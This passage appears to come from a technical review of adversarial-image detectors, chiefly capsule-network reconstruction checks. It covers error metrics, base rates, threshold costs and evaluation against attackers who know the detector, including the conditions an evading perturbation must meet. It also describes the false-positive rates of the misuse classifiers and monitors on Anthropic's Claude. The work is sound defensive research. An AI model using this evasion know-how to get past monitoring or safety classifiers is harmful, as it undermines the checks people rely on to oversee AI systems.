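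A false alarm does less harm here than in a system that rejects flagged images, because the user still gets a caption, though after about 23 seconds instead of two. On average, the captions of clean images were as close to the human-written ones with VALD as without it. However, the model can make the same mistake on most of the copies. For one noisy photograph of two motorcycles, the model's output included a third motorcycle for most of the copies, and so did the combined caption.

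The closest test to a defence-aware attack was M-Attack, which allows for cropping when it builds the perturbation. VALD did not improve the captions of images attacked this way when it used only cropped copies, but it recovered most of the lost quality when it used the full mix of changes. This shows the value of mixing the changes. However, M-Attack was not built to pass VALD's checks, so the result does not show how well VALD would perform against an attacker who knew the mix.

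*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes another detector that doesn't use a generator. The detector records how strongly an image matches many general text prompts and how stable those matches are under weak changes. A small classifier then uses this profile to flag attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the method against attackers who knew the detector.

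### Reconstruction error in a different task

Two studies from 2026 attacked detectors of AI-generated images. Detecting generated images is different from detecting adversarial ones, since a generated image need not fool any classifier and an adversarial image usually starts as a real photograph. But these detectors also use reconstruction error. An image generator can usually rebuild generated images more accurately than real ones, so a *low* error suggests that an image is artificial.

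Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, tested three such detectors with images from four generators. Perturbations of up to 8/255 reduced their accuracy to nearly 0%. When the attacker knew neither the detection method nor the generator used to train the detector, average accuracy was still only 49% to 52%, about what guessing would achieve on an equal mix of real and generated images. Adversarial training and diffusion purification gave limited protection. Jiang and colleagues argue that the detectors fail because the differences left by reconstruction are too faint to survive a perturbation.

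*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for three detectors that use reconstruction error without a trained classifier. The detectors became much worse at telling real images from generated ones as the perturbation limit rose from 1/255 to 10/255, and compression and blurring did not restore their performance.

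These results don't apply directly to detectors of adversarial images. An attacker hides a generated image by raising its reconstruction error, but hiding an adversarial image requires keeping the error low while also fooling the classifier. Raising the error is probably easier, since any change that the generator fails to copy will raise it, and Demchenko and colleagues tested only attacks that raise the error.

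Jiang and colleagues' results are more worrying because they attacked real images too. One of the detectors they tested, AEROBLADE, uses a threshold on the reconstruction error. Their attacks cut its accuracy to near 0%, which means it also classified real images as generated, so small perturbations must have been able to lower the error as well as raise it. Attacks transferred from other detectors left AEROBLADE's accuracy at exactly 50%, the same as if it had given every image the same label. Those attacks may have moved the error in only one direction, and if they only raised it, they would not help hide an adversarial image.

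## Measuring missed attacks against false alarms

Because both error rates depend on the threshold, Qin and colleagues plot the undetected rate against the false positive rate at many thresholds. The plot makes detectors easier to compare, but it is least precise at very low false positive rates, where each point depends on only a few images.

### Drawing and reading the curve

Each image has one reconstruction error, so trying another threshold only takes a new count. For each threshold θ, we count the clean images with an error above θ, which gives the false positive rate. We then count the attacks that fool the classifier and have an error of θ or less, which gives the undetected rate. Qin and colleagues (2020) did this for thresholds from 0 to 20 in steps of 0.4. Here is an invented example with 100 clean images and 100 attacks, 80 of which fool the classifier:

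| Threshold | Clean images flagged | Successful attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 40 | 4 |
| 7 | 12 | 11 |
| 8 | 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 1 | 45 |
| 20 | 0 | 80 |

With the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, these points form a curve that falls from 80% on the left to 0% on the right. The curve starts at the attack success rate because a detector that flags nothing misses every successful attack. Flagging images at random would give a straight line between the two ends. At a false positive rate of 5%, random flagging would miss 95% of the 80 successful attacks, or 76, while this detector misses 20.

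To compare two detectors, we pick an acceptable false positive rate and see which curve is lower there. The answer can depend on the rate we pick, because the curves can cross. *A Few Large Shifts* compares its detector with another, BEYOND, under an attack that targets both the classifier and the detector and changes each pixel by up to 0.01. BEYOND had the lower undetected rate at a false positive rate of 5% (11.6% against 24.6%), but the higher one at 50% (1.2% against 0.4%).

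### Why failed attacks should not count

Qin and colleagues (2019) replaced the true positive rate, the share of all adversarial inputs that the detector flags, because it also counts failed attacks. In their targeted FGSM test on MNIST, only 3% of attacks fooled the capsule network. A detector that flagged only those attacks would have caught every successful attack but had a true positive rate of 3%.

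The difference also matters in less extreme cases. In one CIFAR-10 test in *A Few Large Shifts*, the classifier still labelled 47.2% of CW images correctly. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector missed 9.5% of all CW images, but only 3.9% were both missed and misclassified. The miss rate, which is one minus the true positive rate, was therefore more than twice the rate of successful attacks.

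The true positive rate can also make a detector look better than it is, because it counts attacked images that the classifier still labels correctly. The same paper pairs the detector with an adversarially trained classifier and tests them under an attack aimed at both. The classifier labelled 55.9% of the attacked images correctly, and the detector flagged 73.0% of all attacked images. The paper's other figures imply that the detector flagged about 82% of the attacks that failed to fool the classifier but only 62% of those that succeeded.

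Some recent work still uses the older measure. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports a true positive rate of 96.3% against CW, calculated over all adversarial inputs. This rate does not show how many of the missed 3.7% fooled the classifier.

### How many successful attacks escape

The undetected rate is a product of two numbers:

R = S × E

The success rate S is the share of attacks that fool the classifier, and the escape rate E is the share of those successful attacks that the detector misses. On CIFAR-10, the defence-aware attack of Qin and colleagues (2020) had a success rate of 46.8% and an undetected rate of 28.9% at a 5% false positive rate. The escape rate was therefore 28.9 ÷ 46.8, or about 62%, so the detector missed most of the attacks that fooled the classifier. The undetected rate is lower because it is a share of all attacks, including those that failed to fool the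 classifier.

The same division changes how some of the earlier capsule results look. The table shows results, in percentages, for defence-aware attacks on MNIST from Qin and colleagues (2019). The escape rates are valid only if the success and undetected rates come from the same version of each attack.

| Attack and network | Success | Undetected | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, CapsNet | 50.7 | 33.7 | 66.5 |
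| Targeted, CNN+CR | 98.6 | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| Targeted, CNN+R | 95.5 | 71.2 | 74.6 |
| Untargeted, CapsNet | 88.1 | 37.9 | 43.0 |
| Untargeted, CNN+CR | 99.4 | 87.7 | 88.2 |
| Untargeted, CNN+R | 95.1 | 70.5 | 74.1 |

Against targeted attacks, the capsule network's undetected rate is half that of CNN+CR, but their escape rates are almost the same, so nearly all its advantage comes from a classifier that is harder to fool. Against untargeted attacks, the capsule network's detector itself is better. CNN+CR has the highest escape rate in the untargeted test, although it beat CNN+R in most of the standard attacks.

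Which rate matters depends on what the attacker can check before sending an image. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier but doesn't know about the detector can send only images that fool the classifier, so the escape rate matters to the defender rather than the undetected rate. An attacker who also has a copy of the detector can discard every image it flags. The undetected rate is then the share of pictures for which the attack produces an image that fools the classifier and evades the detector.

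*A Few Large Shifts* defines all three rates separately and counts only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. Detection papers would be easier to compare if they all reported at least two of the three rates, since the third can be calculated from them.

### Detectors that give a single point

The local best and cycle-consistency detectors have no threshold, so each appears on the plot as one point. The cycle-consistency detector has a false positive rate of 33.46% for the capsule network trained without the cycle-consistency loss.

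The owner could cut that rate to 5% by acting on a random 15% of flags (5 ÷ 33.46), but a detector that had caught 80% of successful attacks would then catch only 12%. A threshold does much better because it drops the least suspicious images first.

When Qin and colleagues (2020) run all three detectors together, the false positive rate cannot fall below the share of clean images that the local best or cycle-consistency detector flags, however high θ is. This minimum is the left-hand end of the combined curve. For ordinary PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, they report an undetected rate of about 22% at this point, "with the smallest False Positive Rate". PGD had a success rate of 49.3%, so roughly 45% of the successful attacks went undetected.

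### Combining several detectors

If a system flags an image whenever any of its detectors does, the joint false positive rate lies between two limits:

max FPRᵢ ≤ joint FPR ≤ Σ FPRᵢ

The joint false positive rate equals the largest single rate if the detector with that rate flags every clean image that the others flag. It equals the sum of the individual rates if no two detectors flag the same clean image.

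Suppose that, out of 10,000 clean images, the global threshold detector flags 200, the local best detector 100 and the cycle-consistency detector 150. Together they flag between 200 and 450 images, a false positive rate of 2% to 4.5%. If the three detectors were statistically independent, the rate would be 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.985, or about 4.4%. The real rate would probably be lower, because more than one detector is likely to flag an image that is hard to reconstruct.

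Now suppose the cycle-consistency detector flags 3,346 clean images, as it did without the extra loss. The joint rate rises to between 33.46% and 36.46%. Raising θ until the global threshold detector never fires lowers the upper limit only to 34.46%. The system would still flag a third of clean images even if the other two detectors flagged none.

An attack has to pass every detector in such a system, so adding one can't increase the number of missed attacks if the others stay the same. But if false alarms are capped at 5%, the new detector's false alarms force the owner to raise θ, which lets more attacks past the global threshold. A new detector helps only if it catches more attacks than raising θ lets through.

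Alternatively, the system can flag an image only when two detectors agree. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) does this for an image classifier built on CLIP. One detector averages three scores and compares the average with a threshold. The other draws a fixed boundary between clean and attacked images. Requiring both to flag an image removed 61.9% of the first detector's false alarms and raised the average number of missed attacks only from 1.6 to 1.8 out of 3,066.

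If an image is rejected only when both detectors flag it, the joint false positive rate can't exceed the lower of their individual rates. Even the detector that flags a third of clean images could then be useful as a check on a global threshold detector set to a 5% false positive rate. If the two were independent, both would flag only 1.7% of clean images. But an attack then needs to evade only one of them.

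### The area under the ROC curve

Many papers, including the one by Kalaria and colleagues, summarise the trade-off in one number, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and the AUC is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random clean image. If we count only successful attacks, the undetected-rate curve is the ROC curve flipped vertically and multiplied by the success rate.

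The main advantage of the AUC is that it needs no threshold. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), which addresses the related problem of tampered training data, prefers the AUC because a defender can't easily set a threshold that catches exactly 95% of the bad samples.

But the AUC is also the average true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, and most of those rates are too high to use. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call a false positive rate of 70% "completely unusable in practice". Yet rates above 70% get 30% of the weight in the average, while rates below 5% get only 5%.

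Two very different detectors can therefore have the same AUC. Suppose detector A catches no attacks at false positive rates below 5% and all of them at higher rates. Detector B catches 90% of attacks with almost no false alarms, and its true positive rate climbs steadily to 100% as the false positive rate rises to 100%. Both have an AUC of 0.95. An owner who can accept false alarms on only 1% of clean images would catch no attacks with A and about 90% with B.

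A near-perfect AUC should also be checked against detection rates at fixed false positive rates. *A Few Large Shifts* reports an AUC of 99.99% on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Another test in the paper used the same classifier design and the same perturbation limit of 8/255, but the detector caught only 88.9% of AutoAttack images at a false positive rate of 5% and 93.9% at 50%. A detector that catches at most 93.9% of attacks at false positive rates up to 50% can't have an AUC above 97%, so something else must have differed between the two tests. A reader who saw only the 99.99% AUC would not know about the weaker result.

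### Success at a fixed false positive rate

Bryniarski and colleagues instead report SR@5, the share of targeted attacks that both fool the classifier and escape a detector set to a 5% false positive rate. This is Qin and colleagues' undetected rate at one point on the curve.

Bryniarski and colleagues chose a 5% false positive rate because many earlier papers had used it. They also report SR@50, the attack's success rate when the detector flags half of all clean images. This is an extreme case, since such a detector would roughly halve the system's accuracy on clean images. A high SR@50 is strong evidence for the attacker, because the attack works even against a detector too strict to use, but a low SR@50 is little evidence for the defender.

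Even a 5% false positive rate may be far too high when attacks are rare, and some work from 2026 uses much lower rates. *WaveDetect* (2026), on detecting machine-written text, reports the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%, because a detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly in that range. Wan and Yang set the same target for adversarial images. They also average the true positive rate over false positive rates from 0% to 0.1%. Like the AUC, this covers a range of thresholds, but it leaves out those with too many false alarms to be usable.

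Detectors differ widely under the stricter target. Wan and Yang tested eight of them on ImageNet photographs with changes of up to 3/255, counting only attacks that fooled the classifier. Against PGD, their own detector caught 99.97% of attacks and flagged 27 of 100,000 clean images. The next-best detector, TTP, caught 95.56% and flagged 89, while feature squeezing caught only 21.5%. Against a different attack, TTP caught only 59.1%, while Wan and Yang's detector caught 99.5%. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detectors.

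Other recent results would look much weaker by this standard. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports detectors that catch at least 98.8% of attacks on ImageNet but only keep false positive rates below 55%.

### How many images a rate rests on

A false positive rate p measured on n clean images has a standard error of

√(p · (1 − p) / n)

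and the true rate usually lies within about two standard errors of the measured one. For 33.46% on 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.47 percentage points, so the rate is known to within about one point.

A false alarm rate of 0.1% on the same 10,000 images is only ten false alarms. The true rate could plausibly be between 0.05% and 0.18%, so the test is too small to distinguish a detector that meets a 0.1% target from one with a true rate of 0.15%. Narrowing the range to about 20% either way takes around 100 false alarms, which at this rate requires about 100,000 clean images.

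If a detector flags none of n clean images, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Wan and Yang found no false alarms among 2,000 photographs of food, so the true rate could be as high as 0.15%.

The threshold has sampling error because the defender sets it on a limited number of clean images. In *A Few Large Shifts*, thresholds set on 100 images for a 5% false positive rate gave rates that varied with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, depending on the images chosen. With 2,500 images, the standard deviation fell to 0.25 points.

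Wan and Yang allow for this by aiming below the target false positive rate. Their rule picks the lowest threshold for which the true rate has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 0.1%. With 50,000 clean images, the rule allows only 38 above the threshold, rather than the 50 that make up 0.1%. The rule needs at least 2,995 clean images, because with fewer, even a threshold at the highest score seen doesn't give the required confidence.

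### Thresholds that drift

These calculations assume that future clean images resemble the ones used to set the threshold. *A Few Large Shifts* set a detector's threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, then tested it on altered but unattacked ones. The table shows the results.

| Change to the clean images | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Contrast | 4.7% |
| Brightness | 5.2% |
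| Blur | 6.5% |
| Random noise | 35.0% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% |

With a stricter threshold, the false positive rate can exceed its target by a larger factor. In a separate test, the same paper added random noise of up to 32/255 and kept only images whose label didn't change. A threshold set for a 5% false positive rate flagged 17.5% of these images, three and a half times the target, and one set for 1% flagged 12.4%, more than twelve times the target. A detector that meets a 0.1% target in the laboratory may therefore far exceed it on images from a different camera.

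Resetting the threshold brings the false positive rate back down, but the detector may then catch far fewer attacks. Wan and Yang moved detectors from ImageNet to EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, with thresholds set for a 0.5% false positive rate. GeoLID, a competing detector, flagged 56.95% of the clean satellite images and caught 84.2% of successful attacks. With a new threshold, it flagged 0.2% of the clean images but caught only 28.7% of the attacks, so most of its earlier detections had depended on the high false positive rate.

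Wan and Yang's own detector flagged none of the 2,000 clean satellite images with either threshold and caught every successful attack, so drift is not inevitable. Qin and colleagues did not measure drift for their CIFAR-10 detectors. The detectors without a threshold can also drift, because a change in the images can alter how often a reconstruction gets a different label from the original, and these detectors have no threshold to reset.

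### Comparing the capsule detector with its rivals

Qin and colleagues (2020) compare their three combined detectors with two other methods on CIFAR-10, all at a 5% false positive rate. One is a statistical test that adds noise to the image and checks how the classifier's scores change. The other trains a classifier to recognise the same kind of change. The figures for those two methods come from *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019), which attacked a ResNet-56 classifier on 1,000 test images and tuned the attacks to succeed more than 99% of the time.

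Qin and colleagues print only the undetected rates. This version adds the success and escape rates, all as percentages:

| Attack and detector | Success | Undetected | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW, statistical test | over 99 | 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| CW, trained classifier | over 99 | 0.0 | about 0 |
| CW, capsule detectors | 78.0 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| Defence-aware, statistical test | over 99 | 97.8 | about 98 |
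| Defence-aware, trained classifier | over 99 | 98.4 | about 99 |
| Defence-aware, capsule detectors | 46.8 | 28.9 | 61.8 |

Judged by undetected rate, the capsule detectors appear to miss less than a third as many defence-aware attacks as their rivals. Their lead is smaller when judged by escape rate, at 62% against 98% or more. The rest of the difference comes from the capsule classifier, which gave the attacker's chosen label less than half of the time. The undetected rate is therefore a fair summary for someone choosing a complete system, but it overstates the detector's contribution for someone who wants to add one to an existing classifier.

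Both rival detectors do worse here than random flagging, which would miss 95% of successful attacks, while the capsule detectors do clearly better. Against CW, the capsule detectors have the worst result of the three, but the CW results aren't directly comparable. Qin and colleagues used the original CW attack, whereas the "CW" attacks on the rival detectors were a version of PGD that uses CW's loss.

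The defence-aware attacks also differ, because each was designed for a particular detector. A low escape rate in the table may therefore reflect either a strong detector or a weak attack. Detectors can be compared more fairly on standard attacks. Wan and Yang had all eight of their detectors protect the same classifier and gave them the same saved attack images, so the success rate was identical for each. This method doesn't work for defence-aware attacks, where the quality of the comparison depends on the effort that went into breaking each detector.

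## What false alarms cost when attacks are rare

Anyone who handles a detector's flags needs to know what share of them are attacks. That share depends on both the false positive rate and the base rate, which is the share of all incoming images that are attacks. When attacks are rare, even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

Suppose a service receives a million images, 1,000 of them attacks that fool its classifier, and its detector flags 95% of the attacks, or 950. At a false positive rate of 5%, it also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 clean images. Only 950 of the 50,900 flags, or 1.9%, are then attacks. Bayes' rule gives the general formula, with b for the base rate, D for the share of attacks flagged and F for the false positive rate:

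P(attack | flag) = b · D / (b · D + (1 − b) · F)

| False positive rate | Clean images flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 33.46% | 334,265 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% |

The first row uses the rate of the cycle-consistency detector on the capsule network trained without the matching loss.

The 0.1% base rate and the 95% detection rate, D, are both assumptions, but the base rate matters much more. At a 5% false positive rate, 16% of flags would be real if one image in 100 were an attack, and only 0.02% would be if one in 100,000 were. At the 0.1% base rate, catching every attack instead of 95% would only raise the share of real flags from 1.9% to 2.0%. Keeping D at 95% throughout the table also favors the detector, because a stricter threshold usually catches fewer attacks.

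### An argument from intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this calculation to systems that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. Its example was a small site with 100,000 log events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught both would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day along with the two real ones.

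Someone could still check 102 alarms a day, but Axelsson doubted that anyone would keep doing it. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false, though nobody had run such experiments in computer security. By that standard, even in the 0.1% row of the table, too large a share of the alarms would be false.

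Axelsson also compared published detectors with the required false positive rate. The anomaly detectors, which learn normal behaviour and flag departures from it, all had rates at least ten times too high. Detectors based on reconstruction error work on the same principle.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, raised the question of whether a defense against adversarial images is worth its errors on clean images when attacks are rare. They reproduce a comparison in which a classifier hardened against attacks is less accurate on clean images than an undefended one. The hardened classifier is the better choice only if attacks of the tested kind make up at least 7.1% of inputs.

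The same calculation works for a detector that refuses flagged images. In one CIFAR-10 test in *A Few Large Shifts*, adding a detector with a 5% false positive rate lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.79 points, from 92.49% to 88.70%. It raised the share of PGD attacks that the system handled correctly from 0% to 99.27%. If every mistake counts the same, the loss and the gain balance when attacks are about 3.7% of the inputs. When attacks are rarer than that, the service would make fewer mistakes without the detector.

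### The threshold that costs least

Mistakes rarely count the same, though. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where losing an important email costs more than letting spam through. For a detector of attacks it is often the miss that costs more. Write c_F for the cost of a false alarm, c_M for the cost of a missed attack and M(θ) for the share of attacks missed at threshold θ. The expected cost per image is

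C(θ) = (1 − b) · c_F · F(θ) + b · c_M · M(θ)

Raising θ a little lowers the first term and raises the second. The cost is lowest where the two changes cancel, which happens when

p₁(θ) / p₀(θ) = ((1 − b) · c_F) / (b · c_M)

Here p₁ and p₀ are the densities of reconstruction errors among attacks and clean images, so the left side is how many times more common an error of θ is among attacks than among clean images. Using a single threshold assumes that this ratio keeps rising with the error. Equivalently, the detector should flag an image whenever its chance of being an attack, given its error, exceeds c_F / (c_F + c_M). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should flag any image with more than a 1% chance of being an attack, so its threshold may be right even if most of the images it flags are clean.

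The owner can only compare thresholds that the detector offers. The table gives invented figures for the same million images, but stricter thresholds now catch fewer attacks. The last column shows the ratio of a miss's cost to a false alarm's cost needed for that row to have the lowest total cost.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Attacks missed | Cheapest if a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|
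| 5% | 49,950 | 50 | over 400 times as much |
| 1% | 9,990 | 150 | 36 to 400 times |
| 0.1% | 999 | 400 | 1.7 to 36 times |
| Detector off | 0 | 1,000 | under 1.7 times |

Raising the false positive rate from 1% to 5% adds 39,960 false alarms and catches 100 more attacks, so it is worthwhile only if a missed attack does at least about 400 times as much harm as a false alarm. Raising it further to 33.46% would add another 284,315 false alarms and catch at most 50 more attacks, so a missed attack would have to do at least 5,700 times as much harm as a false alarm. If attacks were ten times rarer, both multiples would be about ten times higher.

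The 5% false positive rate common in the research literature did not come from a calculation like this. *Feature Squeezing* aims for a rate below 5% instead of using the threshold with the highest training accuracy, because most real inputs are harmless and a high false positive rate would make a detector useless. Frosst and colleagues chose 5% without estimating how likely an attack was. A shared rate makes papers easier to compare, but for a deployed service 5% could be far too high or, if a missed attack does enough harm, too low.

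*Trust but Verify* (2019) instead balances the two error rates, treating both kinds of mistake as equally risky. Its false positive rates range from 2% to 17%. Weighting the rates equally makes sense if half of all images are attacks. When only 0.1% are attacks, it implies that a miss is 999 times as harmful as a false alarm.

### What happens to a flagged image

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. Refusing the image is the harshest response, because the sender of a clean image gets nothing. If refusing a clean image is as bad as missing an attack, the detector in the first example has no net benefit at a false positive rate of about 0.1%, because it refuses one clean image for every attack it stops.

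A person can review each flagged image instead, but staff time then limits how many images can be flagged. At 30 seconds per image, reviewing the 50,900 flags at a 5% false positive rate would take 424 hours, and reviewing the 1,949 flags at 0.1% would take 16 hours. If the staff can review 5,000 images in every million, the false positive rate cannot exceed about 0.4%. It would be best to ask reviewers what the picture shows rather than whether it has been tampered with, since the perturbation may be invisible.

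Human review can also remove the reason for an attack. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a driver who made a traffic camera misread a number plate might only cause a person to look at the photo. They add that letting users report a site's mistakes may make even a weak classifier usable.

A slower model can automatically recheck the images that a faster detector flags. ContraNet needs about 17 times the classifier's computation. If it ran only on flagged images, it would add an average of about 0.9 times the classifier's computation per image when the first detector has a 5% false positive rate, but 5.7 times when that detector flags a third of clean images. If the second check cleared 98% of the clean images it received and 5% of the attacks, 999 false alarms and about 900 correctly flagged attacks would remain. The whole system would then have a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the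 first detector's rate stayed at 5%.

The slower model could also be a hardened classifier that relabels the flagged images. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison was six points less accurate on clean images and classified 75% of attacked ones correctly. If the hardened classifier matched that performance and the flagged images were typical, relabelling them at a 5% false positive rate would cause about 2,900 new mistakes and correct the labels of about 700 attacked images. The new mistakes and corrections would be equal at a false positive rate of about 1.2%, roughly twelve times the break-even rate for refusals.

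Some systems can respond to a flagged image even more gently. *AdvQDet* (2024) looks for attackers who probe a classifier with many similar images, and suggests answering a flagged query with a stored prediction, which should do an honest user little harm. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) tests another option, asking for a new picture, on identity photo checks that look for faulty pictures rather than attacks. A simple classifier wrongly rejected 4.8% of acceptable photos. One rule that could ask for a retake cut this to 1.5%, but sent back 7.3% of the photos.

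### Raising alarms on purpose

An attacker may want false alarms. Axelsson mentions old advice to try to get past a building's electronic alarms during normal working hours, when staff are used to false alarms and respond less carefully.

Anyone can set off an image detector. In tests by Qin and colleagues (2019), the capsule network mislabelled 91% of MNIST digits with inverted brightness and flagged practically all of those mistakes, so at least nine in ten inverted digits must have triggered the detector.

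Suppose an attacker sends 50,000 such decoys along with the 1,000 real attacks. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the number of flags rises from 1,949 to nearly 52,000, and the share that are real attacks falls from 49% to 1.8%. That share is slightly lower than it would be with a 5% false positive rate and no decoys. A low false positive rate on ordinary images gives no protection against decoys, because the attacker chooses them. The owner can leave many flags unchecked or raise the threshold, but either choice lets more attacks through.

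An attacker who can tamper with other people's images could also get them refused. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this problem for network monitoring data, where an adversary may shift each harmless record by up to a fixed distance. It proves that an extra check before the system acts cannot increase the rate of false alarms on ordinary data, but notes that this guarantee does not cover the worst case, when an adversary manipulates the data.

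Counting flags per account helps against both decoys and ordinary false alarms. With D = 95% and F = 5%, each flag multiplies the odds of an attack by 19. If one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker who sends only attacks, the chance that an account is an attacker's is 1.9% after its first image is flagged, 27% after its first two are flagged, and 87% after its first three. This assumes that false alarms are independent, which they often aren't, since an honest user with a poor camera may trigger the detector every time.

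Acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector pointless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies to resolve this dilemma.

### Rates that operators accept

Some of the most detailed figures from deployed systems come from Anthropic, whose filters screen conversations with its language model, Claude. The filters look for dangerous requests in text, so their rates are evidence of what an operator will accept, not of what an image detector can achieve. When *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) presented requests as images, two text-only filters never received the pixels. They blocked none of the 200 harmless requests, a false positive rate of zero, but also none of the 100 harmful ones.

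Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are designed to detect attempts to get information about weapons of mass destruction from Claude. The first version refused 0.38% of real traffic. Anthropic reported that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the refusals and the computation required "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

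Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a new version with two stages. A check of Claude's internal activations, which takes little compute, passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the whole system refuses 0.05%. The first stage flags about as much as the research convention allows, but fewer than one in 100 of its flags ends in a refusal. These figures come from a month-long trial on real traffic that began in December 2025. The refusals include any real attacks the system caught, so false alarms were at most 0.05% of traffic. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the flags in the example of a million images would be real attacks.

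Anthropic accepts higher false positive rates where a flag does less harm. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor, in use since June 2026, that has Claude assess each conversation after it has replied, so a false alarm does not delay the reply. At a 1% false positive rate, the monitor catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Each assessment includes a priority score, so human reviewers can start with the most serious cases.

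Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that flagged some queries and had a less capable model answer them. Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. A session can contain many queries, so this figure isn't comparable with the 0.05%.

In biology, the company went much further and blocked almost all queries at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false positives but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. In the cost formula, c_M was enormous, and sending blocked queries to the weaker model kept c_F low. In the company's tests, an August update cut the number of biology queries sent to the weaker model by about 85%.

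The false positive rate can be high for particular users even when the average is low. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% on those from GPQA, a much harder science test. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's safeguards sent every task in the programming benchmark ProgramBench to the weaker model. Similarly, an image detector could reject a third of the pictures from users with noisy cameras while its average over all users stayed close to 5%.

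## Testing the detector against an attacker who knows it

A detector that catches standard attacks has been shown to work only against attackers who don't know about it. Informed attackers can search for images that fool both the classifier and the detector, which is how MagNet and many other defences failed.

For the defender, the number that matters is the share of images for which such an attack exists at all. For targeted attacks, this worst-case undetected rate is

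R* = (1/N) · Σ max [f(xᵢ + δ) = tᵢ and the detector passes xᵢ + δ]

The maximum is over every perturbation δ within the size limit, and the bracket is 1 or 0 as before. Nobody can try every δ, so a tester runs one attack and reports the undetected rate R that it reaches. A successful attack shows that a suitable δ exists, but an attack may also fail because the search was poor. R can therefore be far below R* but never above it.

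A test that uses a weak attack can miss almost all of a detector's failures. In 2019, Qin and colleagues attacked both the classifier and the detector of their capsule network, first in one step and then in many small steps, without changing the network or the detector. On MNIST, 0.3% of targeted attempts went undetected with the one-step attack and 33.7% with the many-step attack. On SVHN, the undetected rate rose from 21.2% to 79.2%.

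### Why the designer's own test may not be enough

By 2020, nearly everyone who proposed a defence tested it against an informed attacker, up from about a third in 2018 and almost nobody in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and got past all of them, although the designers had tested almost all of them against such an attacker. One of the thirteen was the noise-based statistical test that Qin and colleagues compared with their own detectors on CIFAR-10.

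Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences. They suspect that evaluations are weak partly because researchers often reuse an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. They think this kind of test can't be automated, because each defence needs an attack fitted to it. They also say that some of the ideas behind the thirteen defences may still help in another form.

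Designers also have little reason to look for a better attack once their own has failed, and most of the evidence on capsule detectors comes from their designers.

### What an attack must satisfy

Suppose an attacker wants a capsule network to give an image the label t. The altered image x′ must stay within the size limit and satisfy f(x′) = t. Each detector then adds a condition:

- Global threshold: ‖r(vₜ) − x′‖₂ ≤ θ. The reconstruction from the capsule for t must be close to the altered image.
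- Local best: ‖r(vₜ) − x′‖₂ ≤ ‖r(vⱼ) − x′‖₂ for every other class j. No other capsule may rebuild the altered image better.
- Cycle consistency: f(r(vₜ)) = t. The network must also give the reconstruction the label t.

An attacker can meet the first condition either by making the image look more like something the decoder would produce for t, or by finding unusual values of the capsule for t that make the decoder produce the original picture. The cycle-consistency detector is meant to catch the second method.

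If x′ passes both the global threshold and the cycle-consistency detector, then some picture z lies within θ of x′ and the network labels z as t. The altered image is itself at most ε√n from the clean image x, where n is the number of values in the image, so

‖z − x‖₂ ≤ θ + ε√n

On SVHN, with a limit of 16/255, ε√n is about 3.5. An attack on x can work only if the decoder can produce an image within θ + 3.5 of x that the network classifies as t. If every image the network classifies as t also looked like a t to people, every undetected attack would have to start from an image already fairly close to a picture of the target class.

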